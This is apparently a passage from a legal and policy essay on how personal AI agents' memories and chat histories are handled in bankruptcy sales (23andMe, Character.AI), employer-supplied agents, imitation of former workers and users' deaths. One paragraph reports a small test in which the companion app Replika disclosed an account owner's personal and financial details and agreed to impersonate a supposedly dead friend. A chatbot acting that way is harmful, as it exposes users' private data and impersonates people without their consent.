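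Since 2007 the company had warned customers in every version of its privacy statement that a sale of the business might include their data. But elsewhere on its website it also assured them that they controlled their genetic information. The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, wanted the court to consider all these assurances and the policy in force when each customer signed up. The judge considered only the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing.

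This rule is simple, but it lets a company loosen its policy the day before it files for bankruptcy. Someone who left years earlier under a stricter policy would then lose that policy's protection. The judge thought the harm would be limited, because a court can appoint an ombudsman anyway and other privacy laws still apply. He rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive policy frees a bankrupt company from state privacy laws. Otherwise, he pointed out, a streaming service could sell people's viewing histories in bankruptcy even where state law forbade it.

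Those state laws were fairly easy to satisfy, however. Several states require a genetic-testing company to get separate consent before transferring a customer's data. 23andMe planned to move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. The judge held that moving data within the same group of companies to keep the business running didn't require new consent, and that the state laws didn't regulate who owned the subsidiary. An agent's provider could try something similar. A sale of the provider's shares might also avoid the AI AGENT Act's limits on transferring an agent's authority, because the same company would still hold that authority.

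Richards recommended requiring customers' consent before the buyer got their data, or at least before it used the data. The judge refused, partly because customers would be dealing with the same service, staff and privacy policy. He also thought a consent requirement might make the buyer withdraw. 23andMe could then have reorganised instead of selling, which required no consent but would have cost perhaps $20 million. Customers would also have lost the buyer's new promises, such as keeping their personal data from insurers.

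The judge's point about continuity doesn't help former users, who no longer get any service. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy, but the judge accepted that others couldn't, because they had lost their login details, ignored their email or died. 23andMe notified former customers of the possible sale, but planned to send the last notice before the sale closed only to current customers.

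Richards also wanted the buyer to promise never to use the data against customers' best interests, which would have been close to a fiduciary duty. The judge found the idea creative but impractical for a court to impose. Someone would have to decide what the duty required, who could enforce it and where. Anyone drafting a statute like the one Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would have to settle the same questions.

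Courts refused to delay the 23andMe sale, and it closed, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*. California dropped its appeal in August 2025, as Bloomberg Law reports in *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025).

### Character.AI's chat histories

Character.AI, whose users confide in chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but the court has since ordered one to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general.

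The main bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI chose its $10 million offer to open the bidding. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made the company reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bid. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. They say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. *Character.AI may auction private chats from 21 million accounts* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the terms wouldn't oblige the buyer to keep the platform's privacy guarantees, which would give users less protection than the Toysmart settlement did.

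On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. Even if the brand, the apps and the AI models were worth nothing, the buyer would be paying only about $1.50 for each American account. Many users would probably pay that much to have their chats destroyed, but nobody has offered them that option.

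The judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. On 2 December, Pritchard (2026) warned in *Character.AI's Bankruptcy Sale Covers 21 Million Accounts' Chats* that an export requested that day would arrive after the hearing. Users who had not yet requested one could therefore no longer get a copy of their chats and then delete them before the hearing.

### What happens to people who do nothing

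Solvent companies also sell or close personal AI products, usually without a judge's involvement. In December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, which made a wearable device that recorded and transcribed conversations. Siroker's announcement, *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, said the service was ending that day in the EU, the UK and five other countries. Customers there had 14 days to download their data before Limitless permanently deleted it. Customers elsewhere could continue free of charge if they accepted a new privacy policy and new terms, and could export or delete their data at any time. Siroker promised that their data would "remain safe" even if they stopped using the device, but set no date for deleting it. The company could therefore keep 18 months of conversations from a customer in New York who ignored the announcement.

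The agent company Manus gave even less notice. On 11 August 2026, it announced in *A Note to Our Users* that it would become independent again and that, to comply with regulations, it would delete some users' data starting on 23 August. The deletion covered anything they had generated since 29 December 2025. Affected users could back up their data beforehand and restore it two days after the deletion, but those who missed the message lost nearly eight months of work. By contrast, the note-taking app Mem gave users 60 days' notice and help moving their notes (Moody, 2026, *Mem is shutting down*).

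If Maya's provider were English, American bankruptcy rules wouldn't normally apply. A buyer of her records would become their controller and need a lawful basis for using them, while a buyer of the whole company would inherit its existing duties. In *Southern Pacific Personal Loans* (2013), the High Court let liquidators dispose of a failed lender's customer data, apart from what they needed for claims and outstanding access requests. Maya's provider should have very little of her data left to sell after her erasure request. If it still has the log about her holding deposit, the buyer should use it only for that dispute and keep the same expiry date.

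### When the employer supplied the agent

In a variation on Maya's invented case, her employer, a property data company, supplied the agent. She used it to draft reports, but also to look for flats in her lunch breaks, so its 900 memories mix clients' deadlines with her rent limit.

The employer has a good claim to its business records. In English law it normally owns the copyright in what staff write as part of their jobs, and it still needs its client files after someone leaves. But owning a document doesn't entitle a company to use the personal data in it however it likes. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), where an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account, the European Court of Human Rights held that an employer's rules can't eliminate private social life at work.

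| What the agent holds | Example | What should happen when Maya leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Business records | A client's deadline | The employer keeps them |
| The employer's secrets | An unpublished way of estimating rents | The employer keeps them, and Maya can't take a copy |
| General working methods | "Check the figures before sending a report" | The employer keeps them without her name |
| Her habits | "Maya concentrates best before ten" | She can take a copy, and the employer deletes its own |
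| Her writing style | How she greets clients and softens bad news | The same, unless she separately agrees to its use |
| Her private remarks | Her health condition and her £1,650 limit | The same, and no manager reads them |

Maya can also use the general skills she learned in the job, whatever happens to the records.

A manager who sorted the 900 memories would read the private ones. Maya should therefore mark those herself before her last day, and the employer's privacy staff should look only at disputed entries. A worker who loses access on the day they are dismissed needs a supervised chance to mark private memories later. Frazier and Joseph ask whether employment contracts should specify whether work-related memories can follow a worker to a new job. They probably should, because it is easier to agree on this before anyone has resigned. Giving staff a separate space for private use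 would be better still, because there would be less to sort.

### An agent that imitates a former worker

Besides Maya's files, the employer might want the 6,000 turns that show how she answers clients. It could use them to build an agent that keeps answering clients the way she did.

An agent that finds the client's deadline in Maya's old reports is a good search tool, but one that imitates her uses her personal data for a purpose she may never have considered. Under the UK GDPR, the employer needs a lawful basis for the imitation. Maya's consent is a weak basis while she works there, because regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse their employer. It would be stronger after she has left, provided that no reference or final payment depends on it. The employer could instead rely on a legitimate interest, but it would have to explain why it needs an imitation of Maya when her notes contain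 the same facts, and she could object. The agent could hardly count as anonymous, since it resembles the model that mimics a voice in the EDPB's example.

Laws on likeness give office workers less protection. Since 2025 California has refused to enforce some contract terms that let a digital replica do work a person would otherwise have done in person. A term fails if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the worker had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. But the law covers replicas of a person's voice or appearance, so an agent that only writes like Maya would probably fall outside it. English law has no general right to control one's likeness. Celebrities can sue over false endorsements, but this is little help to Maya because few people would buy something on her apparent recommendation.

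Even a worker who agrees to be imitated should ask for an end date. Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025), in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, describe a Meta project that paid people to record their speech, small talk and facial expressions for realistic avatars. They worry that the avatars could last indefinitely, even though the participants consented. If Maya agrees to an imitation, the contract should also set out her pay and the permitted uses. It should forbid the employer to use her name, because clients might otherwise think she still works there and hold her responsible for the agent's mistakes.

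### When the user dies

The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died. Recital 27, in its explanatory introduction, lets member states make their own rules. The rights to see, correct and erase data depend on a living person to use them, and countries have different traditions about what passes to heirs and how long a dead person's privacy deserves protection.

The national rules therefore vary widely. France lets people leave instructions about their data. In Italy, relatives and others with a good enough reason can exercise a dead person's data rights, though people can limit this in advance. Denmark protects people's data for ten years after they die. The UK protects only living people's data, so if Maya died, her provider would no longer owe her anything under the UK GDPR.

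The provider might still owe her confidentiality. In *Bluck v Information Commissioner* (2007), a mother wanted her dead daughter's hospital records, but the daughter's widower objected. An English tribunal held that the hospital's duty of confidence had survived the patient's death, and the mother didn't get the records. A court might not treat a flat-hunting agent like a hospital, though.

Nearly every American state has adopted some version of a 2015 model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under this law, a choice the user made in a provider's tool, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, overrides the user's will, which in turn overrides the terms of service. An executor can read the contents of the user's electronic communications only if the user consented. Without that consent, the executor can still generally get a catalogue of who communicated with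 the user and when, along with most other digital files.

These rules fit personal agents badly. If Maya's chats count as communications, the catalogue would be a useless list of 6,000 exchanges with the same agent. But nobody sent the 900 memories as messages, so they might count as ordinary files. The executor could then read about her epilepsy in the agent's memories but not in the message where she mentioned it.

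### Proposals for dead users' data

van Kempen and colleagues propose that providers should delete a dead user's data and its influence on models if that is what the user wanted. Providers would start after a person the user had chosen confirmed the death, or after a set period of inactivity. Users could instead pass their data to heirs. The heirs might receive the data itself, ask the provider to delete it, or receive only its monetary value without seeing any of it. If someone donated their data to research, the agreement would have to specify its purpose and protect the dead person's dignity. Consent could also expire after, say, five or ten years.

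They also ran a small test of how chatbots respond when someone claims that the account's owner has died. They entered invented personal details and a fake credit card number into three ChatGPT accounts and three accounts on Replika, a companion app. A day later, they asked questions such as whether the chatbot could pretend to be a dead friend. ChatGPT refused to disclose personal details or impersonate anyone, but indicated that a person with access to the account could have the chat history deleted without proving the death. Replika disclosed personal and financial details and agreed to the impersonation. Six accounts are too few to show how often this happens, and what a chatbot says about deletion may differ from what its provider does. Still, a provider shouldn't let its agent decide who counts as an heir.

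### The heirs' needs and the dead person's secrets

Suppose Maya dies and her sister is both her executor and her heir. The sister has practical reasons to see some of the profile. She may need the deposit log to recover money for the estate, and if Maya's illness runs in the family, the profile's information about it could matter for her own health. She may also want to read what Maya wrote because she misses her.

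In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the parents of a 15-year-old who had died inherit her Facebook account, including her private messages, partly because heirs also inherit letters and diaries. But people choose what to write in a diary, whereas many of the agent's memories would go beyond anything Maya said. If the agent had guessed that she resented her sister, Maya could no longer correct the guess, and her sister might believe it for the rest of her life.

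It is hard to say whether anyone can harm Maya after her death, but the rule matters to living users, who would confide less in an agent if they expected their families to read everything. The profile could also expose other people's secrets, such as what a friend told Maya about a divorce.

Maya's instructions should therefore come first. If she left none, the provider should give her executor the records needed to settle the estate, and perhaps information that matters to a relative's health, but not the whole profile. The executor could ask a court for more. Nobody should build an imitation of her unless she agreed to it while alive. Van Kempen and colleagues mention that someone used the identity of Jennifer Crecente, a young woman who had been murdered, for a Character.AI chatbot without consent.

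### Fresh consent, the old promises or deletion

When a profile passes to a buyer, an employer or an heir, the new holder could ask for fresh consent or take the profile under the existing promises. Alternatively, the old holder could delete the profile before the transfer.

Fresh consent gives people the most control, since they can consider who is asking and why. But many won't reply. If only one customer in ten answered a buyer's email, the other nine would lose their histories or find them locked, although some would have agreed. Fresh consent works best for a use the person couldn't have expected, such as imitating a former worker.

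Transferring the profile under the old promises keeps the service running and preserves its value for creditors. In the 23andMe case, many creditors were current or former customers affected by a data breach, so protecting customers' privacy could reduce their compensation. But a promise is less reassuring when the new owner would profit from breaking it, as a letting agency would with Maya's limit.

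Deletion by default protects people who never see the notice, but it can also destroy data they wanted to keep. Two weeks' warning is too short for anyone who is ill or travelling. A company should give at least 60 days' notice and then lock the data for a few months before erasing it.

For current customers, the buyer should usually keep the seller's promises and get fresh consent for any new use. Former users gain nothing from the service continuing, so the seller should delete their profiles before the sale and keep only records that still serve a specific purpose. An employer should do the same with a departing worker's private remarks after giving the worker a chance to copy them.

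After a death, the provider should wait long enough for an executor to come forward, perhaps a year, and then delete the profile unless the user left other instructions. If nobody reports the death, the provider won't know when to start counting. Richards suggested that 23andMe get around this by deleting the accounts of customers who hadn't logged in for years and didn't answer emails.
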